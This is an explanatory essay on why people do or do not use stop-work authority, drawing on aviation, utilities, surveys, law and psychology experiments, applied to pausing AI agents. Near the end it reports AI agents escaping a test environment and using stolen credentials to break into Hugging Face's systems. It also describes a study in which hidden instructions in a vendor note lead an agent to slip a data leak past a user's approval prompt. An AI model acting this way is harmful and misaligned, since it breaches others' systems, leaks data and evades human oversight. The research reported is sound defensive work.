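Airlines, unlike factories and hospitals, can count the times when people should have stopped, so they can work out how often people did. Before landing, an aircraft should be stable by a set height, which means it is lined up with the runway and flying at the right speed and rate of descent. If it isn't, airlines generally instruct the pilots to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Aircraft record their speed and position, so an airline can find the unstable approaches that pilots continued as well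 as those they broke off.

Pilots continue nearly all unstable approaches. *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) reports that about 96% of approaches are stable and that only around 3% of the rest end in a go-around. At those rates, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and pilots would break off 1,200 of them. The 3% figure was already several years old by then, as *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) had set out to explain why pilots continue 97% of unstable approaches.

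The 3% measures compliance with a rule, however, and the rule may require too many stops. In the surveys for *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), pilots did not regard the criteria as realistic. Crews also reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that the foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds from very low-risk approaches.

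If going around was the safer choice in only a tenth of unstable approaches, or 4,000 per million approaches, and all 1,200 go-arounds were among them, then pilots went around in 30% of the cases that warranted it. They would still have missed 2,800, but the rate would be only 3% if every unstable approach warranted a go-around. The true share that warrants one is unknown, and probably depends on which criterion the aircraft failed to meet and by how much.

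Some missed stops lead to accidents. The foundation studied sixteen years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and judged that a go-around would have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis add that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have multiplied 83% by 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing. This assumes that go-arounds would prevent the same share of those accidents as of runway excursions, so the 54% is less reliable than the 83%.

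More than half of the landing excursions followed an approach that was fully stable until the landing, so those flights would have passed a check at a set height. Blajev and Curtis therefore want pilots to treat the go-around as available throughout the landing. They also recommend automatic alerts, which they think could improve decisions more than any other single measure, and want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Most stop-work programmes review only the stops that people made, so managers don't learn about the times when people should have stopped but didn't.

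### Estimating the denominator for an AI agent

An agent's software can automatically record every pause, but not the pauses that should have happened. The accounts department could estimate how many were missed by checking a random sample of the payments that nobody stopped. Car makers have a comparable measure, the share of vehicles that reach the end of the line without needing rework, since each vehicle that does need it has passed many people who might have caught the fault.

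Suppose that in one month the clerks pause the invoice agent 12 times, and 9 of the pauses are justified. The agent also makes 10,000 payments that nobody stops. An auditor checks 500 of these at random and finds 3 that a clerk should have stopped. At that rate, there would be about 60 bad payments among the 10,000, so the clerks caught 9 out of roughly 69, a usage rate of about 13%.

With only 3 bad payments in the sample, the true number of missed payments could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175, which would put the usage rate between 43% and 5%. A larger sample would narrow the range. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one occasion. If a single fault produced all 60 bad payments, one pause at the right moment would have prevented them, so they count as one missed stop. The auditor should count only faults that a clerk could have seen at the time. Missing a duplicate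 that shows up only in the supplier's own books doesn't show that a clerk was unwilling to stop the work.

### Crews that stop work every day

Sampling can be used to estimate how many stops people miss, but a researcher has to be there to find out what they were thinking. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the lead researcher spent three months inside a water utility. Most of the evidence comes from the department that repairs burst pipes, leaks and faulty valves, where he went out with six crews, ten operators in all. He rode in the passenger seat, watched them work and questioned them between jobs. He also interviewed supervisors, area managers and safety advisers.

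Some crews were one operator with a plumber's training and a truck, while others were two operators with an excavator. A dispatch office assigned their jobs, often based on a vague phone call from a member of the public. The researchers defined a stop-work decision broadly, as any case where a crew considered not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members, whatever it then decided.

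By that definition, the crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of nearly half their jobs, in several cases after only looking at the site. Two-person crews did so less often, but still more than once a week on average. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Sometimes the dispatcher and the crew both expected, before anyone arrived, that the job would come back.

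The operators did not think of these as safety decisions. They were working out how best to get the job done. In the cases the researcher saw, they handed a job over because:

- another crew had better tools for it;
- it needed more people;
- it would run past the end of the shift;
- it would cut off the water to many customers at a busy time, such as dinner; or
- it lay inside a railway corridor and nobody had arranged a rail observer.

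Only the last of these is plainly a safety rule, but several of the others also improve safety. A crew is less likely to get hurt if it is bigger, has the right equipment, or hasn't already worked a full shift.

Written procedures had much less influence. Before hazardous work, the operators filled in checklists on a tablet, and they were supposed to cancel the job or get special permission if they could not meet every item. All but one of the crews said at least one checklist they had completed that day contained an impossible item. Some ticked the impossible items, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would have faced the same item with the same tools.

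Something similar happened with the vehicle checks at the start of each shift. One operator estimated that a two-person crew would need two hours to do them all thoroughly. Crews also lacked the skill to judge some of the parts, and their depots had nowhere to clean the excavators. The crews went through the lists but gave less attention to slow or difficult items.

The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, at the railway. The operator suspected before he left the yard that the job might be on the train lines. When he confirmed this at the site, he phoned his supervisor and the dispatcher to say he needed a rail observer. He did not open the checklist before or after the calls, but he evidently knew what it required. Unlike the impossible items on the checklist, this requirement could be met. The utility could arrange an observer, and a crew could then do the job more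 safely.

Stopping was easy partly because crews didn't have to justify it. They told the dispatcher what the job needed, and the dispatcher took their word. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not suffered for it. One operator dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". New operators learned when to hand a job over as part of learning the trade.

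They also had reasons to carry on. Crews did not like to leave a hole they had dug, because someone might fall in or colleagues might have to dig it out again. They felt more pressure to finish when customers had no water. At the most remote depot, operators often heard what became of the jobs they had handed over, and they talked more about the burden on their colleagues. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept going.

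### Whether people really use the right so rarely

Havinga and colleagues conclude that stopping work need not be a difficult or momentous decision, and that employers might get more from offering crews another way to do a job than from assertiveness training or stop-work policies. Their study seriously challenges the idea that people hardly ever stop work. A log of formal safety stops at the utility might have contained only the railway job for the whole period, while the dispatcher's records would have shown operators handing back work almost every day. A company that looked only at the log would have thought its workers weren't speaking up.

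Some of the evidence for rare use may have this flaw. Where a manager can't recall a single stop, workers may still have quietly postponed dangerous jobs or passed them to someone better equipped. The Dearborn figure could similarly omit any faulty trucks that workers sent to the repair bays, although those trucks would have continued down the line without stopping work.

We can't calculate a usage rate from this study either, because the researchers counted the jobs that crews stopped or considered stopping, but not the ones they should have stopped and didn't, which may well include some of the hurried vehicle checks. The study covered ten operators in one organisation and had no comparison with a workplace where managers listened less, so it is also too early to dismiss policies and training. The utility's crews may have found stopping easy because their managers had been supporting them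 for years.

Most importantly, the crews were stopping their own work. They did not have to interrupt a colleague or contradict a superior, as the nurse at Virginia Mason did, and they rarely left a job undone for good. The 60% of workers in the RAD Group's poll who said they would not speak up were considering a harder situation. Both findings can be true, since people can readily rearrange their own work even if many of them hold back when stopping means confronting someone.

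People don't always stop when they have an alternative. Pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches, even though going around would give them a second approach that may well be stable. One difference from the water crews is that go-arounds are rare and carry their own risks, while the crews handed over jobs so often that nobody remarked on it.

Stopping an AI agent could become just as ordinary if staff could pass a doubtful case from the agent to a colleague, with a note on what the case needs, as a plumber hands a deep pipe to a crew with an excavator. The clerk would not have to accuse the agent of malfunctioning or persuade anyone that she was right, but she would need a colleague with the time and skill to take the invoice. If the company cut its accounts staff when it bought the agent, she is like a crew with an urgent leak and no replacement, and she will probably let the payment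 go through.

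## Surveys, focus groups and retaliation records

A researcher who rides with a repair crew can see it hand a job back, but a worker who notices a hazard and does nothing looks much like one who never noticed it. To learn why people stay silent, researchers mostly have to ask them. The answers are imperfect evidence, because people forget and may prefer reasons that make them look prudent rather than timid.

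### What the RAD Group's poll measured

Safety+Health's figure for the poll, that more than 60% of workers would not speak up, is probably a mistake. In the firm's own account, Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, report that respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2 of them, or 39%. The other 61% is a share of unsafe acts that seems to have been misreported as a share of workers. It is also based on what workers remembered doing, while the magazine's version describes what they expected to do.

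The title of *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported*, from the safety association NASP, is misleading in another way. Workers who avoid confronting a colleague may still report the hazard on an observation card, which many companies use.

A 39% intervention rate could mean that about 60% of workers never speak up, in which case an employer could find the others and put them where the hazards are. It could also mean that nearly everyone speaks up some of the time, in which case more witnesses would help. If three people saw the same act and each had an independent 39% chance of intervening, the chance that all three stayed silent would be about 23%. But the witnesses may not be independent. If nobody on a rig ever challenges the senior driller, three witnesses are no better than one. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

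The 39% is a rough usage rate. Ragain and his colleagues ran the survey online and anonymously in 2010, and sampled a cross-section of staff at each participating company. Even so, the figure is probably too high for frontline staff, because people tend to remember their own good deeds. The sample also ranged from roustabouts, who do manual work on drilling rigs, to chief operating officers, who risk little by telling someone to put on a harness. The rate for formally stopping a job may be much lower, since even a quiet word could count as an intervention.

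Respondents intervened more often, in 62% of cases, when they also recorded the unsafe act in their company's observation programme. Filling in a card may prompt people to speak, but it is just as likely that people prefer to record the cases they dealt with, because reporting a hazard they did nothing about makes them look bad.

EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), by the same researchers, covers why people don't speak up. Of the respondents, 97% had a policy that allowed them to stop unsafe work. When asked what usually held them back, about 25% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said speaking up would make no difference.

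These expectations were realistic. Respondents reported that colleagues reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. The colleague did not stop in 21% of cases and later went back to the unsafe behaviour in 52%. Ragain and colleagues estimate that workers immediately stop about a third of the unsafe acts they see and permanently change about a fifth.

They infer that silent workers had tried to intervene before and failed. The answers don't establish this, since a worker can learn that a colleague has a temper by watching someone else intervene. They also think people intervene badly because they misjudge each other. When asked why others act unsafely, 82% of respondents said that people usually don't want to make the extra effort. Only 8% gave that reason for their own unsafe acts, while 59% said they usually don't realise they are acting unsafely. Respondents may well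 have judged themselves too kindly, but someone who assumes a colleague is lazy is likely to lecture them when pointing out the danger would have been enough.

An AI agent doesn't take offence, so the accounts clerk may worry less about angering a colleague, though the manager who bought the agent might take offence. Correcting an agent can still be futile if every run starts from the same instructions, because the fault will come back until someone changes them.

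### Whether supervisors discourage people

The survey doesn't support a statement as strong as the one in The RAD Group's April 2011 press release, which said that employees stay silent "NOT because of company pressure or pressure from supervisors and peers". The two leading reasons account for only about 44% of the answers, and neither article breaks down the rest. Fear of a colleague's anger is also a form of peer pressure. Michael Allen, who co-wrote both articles, told Safety+Health that workers feared retribution or some other punishment, and that some worried about being ostracised.

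The RAD Group sells training and consulting, and in its press release it urges companies to treat the "Safety Intervention Conversation" as a core skill. It has more to gain from finding that workers lack this skill than from finding that managers punish them. This incentive doesn't justify rejecting its figures, but its explanation of them needs independent support.

Some evidence from the same industry contradicts it. Shortly before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, crew members told surveyors that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. A reader who commented on Ragain and colleagues' article described reporting a hazard that the bosses considered acceptable. When a government inspector later noticed the hazard and asked about it, the reader answered truthfully, and the company had to correct it. The reader said the bosses then took revenge,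 and an early performance review ended in a layoff. One anonymous comment can't show how common this is, and the employer might tell the story differently.

### Ten focus groups in the gas industry

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Many organisations give their workers a document with a name like "Authority to Stop an Unsafe Task", and the researchers studied what helps or hinders people in using it. They concluded that stopping depends on procedural, social, technical and non-technical circumstances as well as on an individual's willingness.

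Havinga and colleagues, who started their study of water crews from these findings, summarise the obstacles. Workers were afraid of how others would respond, and they could disagree about whether a task was dangerous. Having to justify a stop also put them off. Their experience, their job security and whether others would find them credible mattered too. A new worker on a temporary contract could face all of these obstacles at once, even if company policy gave her the same authority as a foreman.

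Procedures and stop-work policies helped by giving people something to cite. Telling a colleague that the rules require a second person is easier than telling him he is being reckless, because the speaker doesn't have to defend her own judgement. Support from managers and teammates also made stopping easier.

At the water utility, by contrast, written checklists almost never led to a stop. The two findings are compatible because a worker may decide to stop for practical reasons, then cite the policy for protection if anyone objects. The water crews rarely met objections, so they had little need for that protection.

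Focus groups have their own bias. David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, points out in The Safety of Work podcast's *Ep.75 How are stop work decisions made?* that the researchers never observed anyone deciding to stop. He compares the groups to a team meeting. Workers who fear their colleagues' scorn would have to admit it in front of them. Workers also recall a dramatic confrontation more readily than a job that someone quietly put off until morning. Ten discussions can establish that an obstacle exists, but not how many workers it keeps from stopping work.

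### Punishment, futility, loyalty and production pressure

Workers who are afraid of their manager need different help from those who think nobody will listen. The United Steelworkers guide lists ten reasons workers don't use stop-work authority, and management retaliation is only one. Some workers assume that hazards are part of the job or the decision belongs to management. Others think a stop won't achieve anything because managers have left earlier hazards uncorrected.

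Loyalty can silence people who don't fear punishment. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, describes workers who don't want to alienate a colleague, particularly a more experienced one, by calling out risky behaviour. Production pressure can involve loyalty too. Safety+Health mentions workers who knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up. The speaker in the title of Weber and colleagues' study faces the same difficulty, already having the right to stop but worrying about the work that won't get done.

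The clerk's stopping threshold shows roughly how these reasons combine. As before, suppose she loses 10 from a false stop and gains 20 from a justified one, so she stops the agent only if the chance of a fault is above 33%. Now suppose that only 48% of justified stops achieve anything lasting, the success rate reported by the RAD Group's respondents. Her average gain from a justified stop falls to 9.6, and her threshold rises to 51%. Alternatively, suppose that she loses 5 in goodwill or extra work with every stop, right or wrong. The right-hand column is for the case where her employer has removed the whole penalty for false stops.

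| What the clerk expects | Threshold with the penalty | Threshold without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No other difficulty | 33% | 0% |
| Only 48% of justified stops achieve anything | 51% | 0% |
| Every stop costs her 5 | 50% | 25% |
| Only 48% achieve anything, and every stop costs her 5 | 77% | 52% |

A complete amnesty works well for a clerk who fears only punishment. If she also expects to annoy her colleagues and to achieve nothing half the time, then even with the amnesty she won't stop the agent until a fault is more likely than not. All the numbers except the 48% are invented, but according to NASP, Phillip Ragain of the RAD Group thinks real stop-work authority has the same limit, because it removes only the fear of formal punishment.

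Some policies also expose workers to punishment for not stopping. Employers often require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and Havinga and colleagues note that an employer can then hold them accountable if they carry on and an accident follows. The threat of a penalty should make workers readier to stop, which may be what the employer wants. But the employer can penalize only someone who evidently saw the hazard, so workers also have a reason not to look closely or write down what they saw. The United Steelworkers guide recommends that contracts prohibit blaming workers who didn't stop.

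### Safety climate and psychological safety

Workers learn what to expect partly by watching what happens to each other. Safety climate is what the workers in a group believe about which safety-related behavior their managers and colleagues reward and punish. It can differ from the written policy. For example, the policy may call for praising people who stop work, while everyone knows that the supervisor will resent them for it.

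Psychological safety is a broader idea, the shared belief in a team that people can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without the others humiliating or penalising them. A crew could have high psychological safety and still have a poor safety climate if its members argue freely but agree that harnesses are a waste of time.

Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. Workers rate how far they agree with statements about their supervisor or team, and the researchers average the answers for each group. They should also check that the members of a group broadly agree, because otherwise there is no shared belief to measure. According to eLCOSH's *Safety Culture and Climate in Construction*, a workshop report, neither researchers nor companies have settled on a standard survey, although the existing ones have much in common. An employer therefore can't simply compare its score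 with another firm's score from a different questionnaire.

It is also hard to tell whether a good climate causes people to speak up. The RAD Group's poll researchers argue in EHS Today that speaking up also affects the climate, because when supervisors and respected colleagues rarely challenge unsafe behaviour, workers conclude that the company doesn't really care about its safety rules. If so, teams where people speak up will tend to have better climate scores even if the climate did nothing to encourage them. And when the same people rate their team and report their own behaviour, a cheerful worker may give high answers to both.

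Neither the poll nor the ten focus groups measured how strongly climate or psychological safety is associated with speaking up. They can't show, for instance, whether a better climate would raise the 39% to 45% or to 80%. The focus groups do suggest that support from managers and teammates matters to workers, which is consistent with climate having an effect.

A good climate for physical safety may not extend to software. A hospital that thanks a nurse for halting an operation might still treat her as a nuisance if she pauses the agent that schedules operations, especially if managers have staked their reputations on it. To find out, an employer would have to ask staff about agents specifically.

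### What American law protects

A company's promise not to punish people protects them better if someone outside the company can enforce it. In the United States, section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to discriminate against workers for exercising their rights under the act. These include the right to complain about a hazard and a narrow right to refuse one's own assignment, but not a general right to stop work. Someone who halts a colleague's job might argue that she was complaining about a hazard, but no rule plainly covers the stop itself.

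According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, a worker has 30 days after the retaliation to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). That is a short deadline for someone who has just lost her job and may not know about section 11(c). OSHA then considers whether the law protects what she did and whether the employer acted against her because of it. If OSHA finds in her favour, it can negotiate a settlement, recommend reinstatement with back pay and damages, or refer the case for the government to take to court. If it doesn't, she may be unable to sue under section 11(c) herself, though state law may offer another option.

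Section 11(c) would be of little use to most people who work with AI agents, because it covers workplace safety and health, and a mistake such as paying an invoice twice doesn't injure anyone. According to a legal article on JD Supra, OSHA also investigates retaliation under 24 other federal statutes, covering subjects such as food safety, financial fraud and health insurance. One of those might protect a bank employee who reports that an agent's transactions are fraudulent. But a clerk who pauses an agent over an ordinary mistake would have to rely on her company's policy or on a contract, such as the union agreements that protect people who stop work even when they turn out to be wrong.

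### What happens to complaints

Most people who complain to OSHA about retaliation get nothing from it. ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013) reports that the agency received 2,787 complaints in fiscal year 2012 under the 22 statutes it then enforced. OSHA dismissed 1,665, workers withdrew 565, and 405 were settled. Dismissals therefore made up about 63% of these three outcomes and settlements about 15%, but these percentages exclude any complaints that OSHA upheld. The figures are fourteen years old and cover all 22 statutes, so the shares for workplace safety alone may differ.

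The outcomes don't show how many of these workers suffered retaliation. According to NBC New York's *OSHA Whistleblower Complaints*, a settlement is an agreement that OSHA brokers between the worker and the employer, and an employer may settle just to avoid the expense of a dispute. A worker may withdraw her complaint because she has found another job. OSHA may dismiss a complaint because the employer had a good reason to fire the worker, but also because she can't prove the motive or because the law doesn't protect what she did.

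A 15% chance of a remedy is not very reassuring to someone deciding whether to stop work. If a worker with the accounts clerk's stakes expected to recover her entire loss 15% of the time, her expected loss from a false stop would fall from 10 to 8.5, and her threshold from 33% to about 30%. The law may do more good by deterring employers from retaliating, but complaint figures can't measure that.

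The small number of complaints, 2,787 in a workforce of well over 100 million, doesn't show that workers worry too much, because people who stay silent give their employers nothing to punish. Suppose workers at one company stop work 500 times a year, and the company punishes one stop in every 100. Workers at another company stop work only ten times a year, and it punishes half of those stops. Each company punishes five people, so a regulator who counted complaints would see no difference, although workers at the second company have far more reason to be afraid.

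Finding out whether the fear is justified would require dividing the number of people who suffered retaliation by the number who stopped work or spoke up, and OSHA's figures contain neither number. Complaints to OSHA rose by 44% between fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2012, but the increase could reflect more retaliation, greater awareness of the law, or the new statutes that Congress kept adding to OSHA's responsibilities.

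The United Steelworkers guide advises workers to stop work as a group, through their union, because it says employers are then much less likely to retaliate. It gives no figures, and the union has an interest in recommending union action, but the advice is plausible because an employer can't easily single out one person when a whole crew stops. Conferring takes time, though, so the advice suits a hazard that can wait better than it suits an agent that keeps making payments.

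### Whistleblower protection and AI

Some of the people who build AI systems have legal protection that the clerk lacks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

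The act protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. None of this helps someone whose employer only uses an agent, and few faults in an office agent would come near the threshold for a catastrophe.

European law covers more workplaces. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act, so the directive can protect employees of a hospital or bank as well as those of a developer. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a detriment, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. But she must be reporting a breach of the law, and the act's duties for high-risk systems will not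 apply until December 2027. Before then, an agent's poor decisions about job applicants may not breach those duties.

Both laws protect people who disclose information, but neither gives employees the right to halt a model or an agent. An employee who did so without permission could not count on either law for protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had fired publicly disagreed about the reason for the firings. The dispute followed an incident, revealed by OpenAI in July, in which many of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

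*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the violations.

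The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

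These accounts don't settle who is right. An employee who does valuable safety work can still mishandle confidential information, and an employer can use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. The dispute also concerned communication, and none of the three had stopped a model or an agent, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI would treat someone who did.

The dismissals could still affect what other employees are willing to do. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. They have an interest in saying so, but colleagues who can't tell which messages to METR were acceptable may send fewer of them whether or not the researchers' account is true. SB 53 would probably not reassure them much, because it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients, even those the company has invited in.

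## Experiments on speaking up and intervening

Surveys collect only the reasons people are aware of and willing to give. An experimenter can change one circumstance, such as the number of witnesses or the manner of the person in charge, and see whether people act differently. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the participants were wrong about what had influenced them.

### A seizure over the intercom

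For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women, to what seemed to be a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a small room and spoke to the others over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. A young man who had mentioned having seizures began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell the assistant in the corridor.

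The man's voice cut out after about two minutes. The more witnesses a student thought there were, the less likely she was to have reported the seizure by then.

| Witnesses, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one witness would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| Herself and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
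| Herself and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated, not observed, because each student was really the only witness. Like the earlier formula for false stops, the calculation assumes that people act independently, so for five witnesses, each with a 31% chance of helping, it gives 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. The victim would therefore have been about as likely to get help within two minutes from five people as from one, but he would have waited longer. Darley and Latané calculate that within the first 45 seconds of the seizure, a single witness would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all.

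Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the other people but that this had not affected what they did. An employer who asks staff whether they leave faults for colleagues to deal with could get an equally sincere and mistaken answer. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané believe that most were still undecided when time ran out, rather than having decided not to help, partly because they were afraid of looking foolish by overreacting.

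### Fights on street cameras

Victims in real public places seem to get help more often than this experiment might suggest. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence, in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them.

This is compatible with the intercom experiment, because one person's chance of helping is different from the victim's chance of getting help. In the average conflict, about four of roughly 16 bystanders intervened to calm it. If 16 people act independently, each needs only a 14% chance of intervening for the victim to have a 91% chance of help. In the intercom experiment, the drop in each student's willingness to help almost exactly cancelled the advantage of having more witnesses. On the street, the advantage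 outweighed any such drop, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

Unlike the students, the street bystanders could also see the danger and each other. Some may have been friends of the people fighting, since the researchers counted everyone present except the two main opponents as bystanders. They also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions. Perez cites the footage as evidence that the inaction at Davis station, where nobody stopped the escalator for more than twenty minutes, was unusual. But the two riders who pulled at Steven McCluskey would probably count as having intervened by the standard used for the footage, although neither pressed the stop button.

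The type of record also affects how often bystanders appear to intervene. Philpot and colleagues mention an earlier study of official case files that found a bystander had tried to mediate in only 10.8% of assaults. Case files can easily leave out someone who stepped between two men for a few seconds.

The footage supports giving many people the right to stop an AI agent, provided they can see the fault as clearly as they would see a fight.

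### Training people to speak up

Training should help people who stay silent because they don't know how to object. *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996) describes an experiment with 60 college students. Training focused on attitudes and training focused on skills both improved students' attitudes towards speaking up in a team, but changing their behaviour required practice and feedback. So if a company shows its staff a video about the pause button and then asks whether they would use it, more of them may say yes without becoming more likely to use it.

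Airlines have long taught junior pilots to challenge captains. Havinga and colleagues cite work by Jentsch and Smith-Jentsch from 2001 as evidence that such training can make people more willing to challenge superiors in training situations. They add that researchers have not found safety benefits from the airlines' broader teamwork training, called crew resource management, as a whole. Accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect, but people's greater willingness to speak up in training is not evidence that flights are safer.

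Hospitals have run randomised trials, with mixed results. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions who were attending a compulsory course on managing crises. The researchers gave 35 the workshop before a simulated operation and the other 36 afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each caused one problem. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more in any of the three cases.

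The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If half of the untrained doctors had spoken up, the difference would have been statistically significant only if about three quarters of the trained ones had done so. The doctors' explanations suggest why a workshop might not be enough. The obstacles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. A doctor who has learned how to phrase an objection may still not know whether she is right. The doctors said that getting a second opinion helped, and an employer can arrange that without training people to speak up.

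Two other trials had better results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* contrasts the Boston trial with an earlier one by Pian-Smith and colleagues, in which anaesthesiologists spoke up better after a similar workshop. But Pian-Smith's team had told participants to expect opportunities to practise speaking up, so the improvement may reflect skill more than willingness. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), anaesthesia residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents given only general teamwork training.

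Training can probably teach people how to object, but it is less clear that they will do so when an occasion arises without warning. Taylor and colleagues (2024) call efforts to train junior staff to object largely unsuccessful, in part because the efforts overlook the leader's responsibility for making it safe to do so.

### How the person in charge behaves

A leader can make it easier or harder for someone to raise the same objection. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports a randomised trial with 55 medical students. They learned on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, and then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them with remarks such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." He then told each student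 to cut without burning first.

Twenty-three (82%) of the students the surgeon had encouraged questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) of those he had discouraged. Both groups had received the same training, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. But the trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. A company whose managers are busy but not discouraging therefore can't assume that asking them to be more welcoming would produce the full increase of 52 percentage points.

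A similar trial, *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015), found no significant effect. It put 34 anaesthesia trainees through a simulated airway emergency with a senior doctor who behaved either strictly or inclusively and made clearly wrong decisions. Each trainee had four opportunities to challenge him. The median score for the trainees' best challenges was 3.5 when he was inclusive and 3.0 when he was strict, a difference that could have arisen by chance in such a small trial (p = 0.06). Trainees in both groups challenged him ineffectively.

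The medical student was holding the instrument, so she could prevent the mistake by not cutting, but the anaesthesia trainee had to persuade a senior doctor to change his mind. A clerk with no control over an agent is in the trainee's position, because she must convince an administrator before anything stops. With a working pause button, she is closer to the student's position, because she can hold the payments before arguing about them.

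Hostility can also impair people's work in general. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* describes a trial in which anaesthesia residents performed worse during a simulated haemorrhage when an actor played an impatient surgeon. Staff with a bad-tempered manager may therefore fail to stop an agent when they should, even if they would have been willing to speak up.

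For reasons like these, some researchers want to train leaders as well. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* describes 13 simulations, with 39 participants in all, in which an obstetrician deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally. Senior doctors who took part then reflected on how they encouraged or discouraged objections. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that such reflection makes anyone speak up more. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American accident investigators have recommended role-play so that first officers can practise voicing concerns and captains can learn a leadership style that supports them.

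### Approving what an AI agent is about to do

In the surgical trial, the students knew the correct procedure but found it hard to object. In experiments with AI agents, people often fail to notice that anything is wrong. Several of these experiments use approval prompts, in which the agent asks a person for permission before it acts. A prompt is easier to use than a stop button in one respect, because the agent waits for an answer instead of continuing until someone stops it.

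*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless-looking permission request. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself gives the user a reason to refuse.

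The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
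| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

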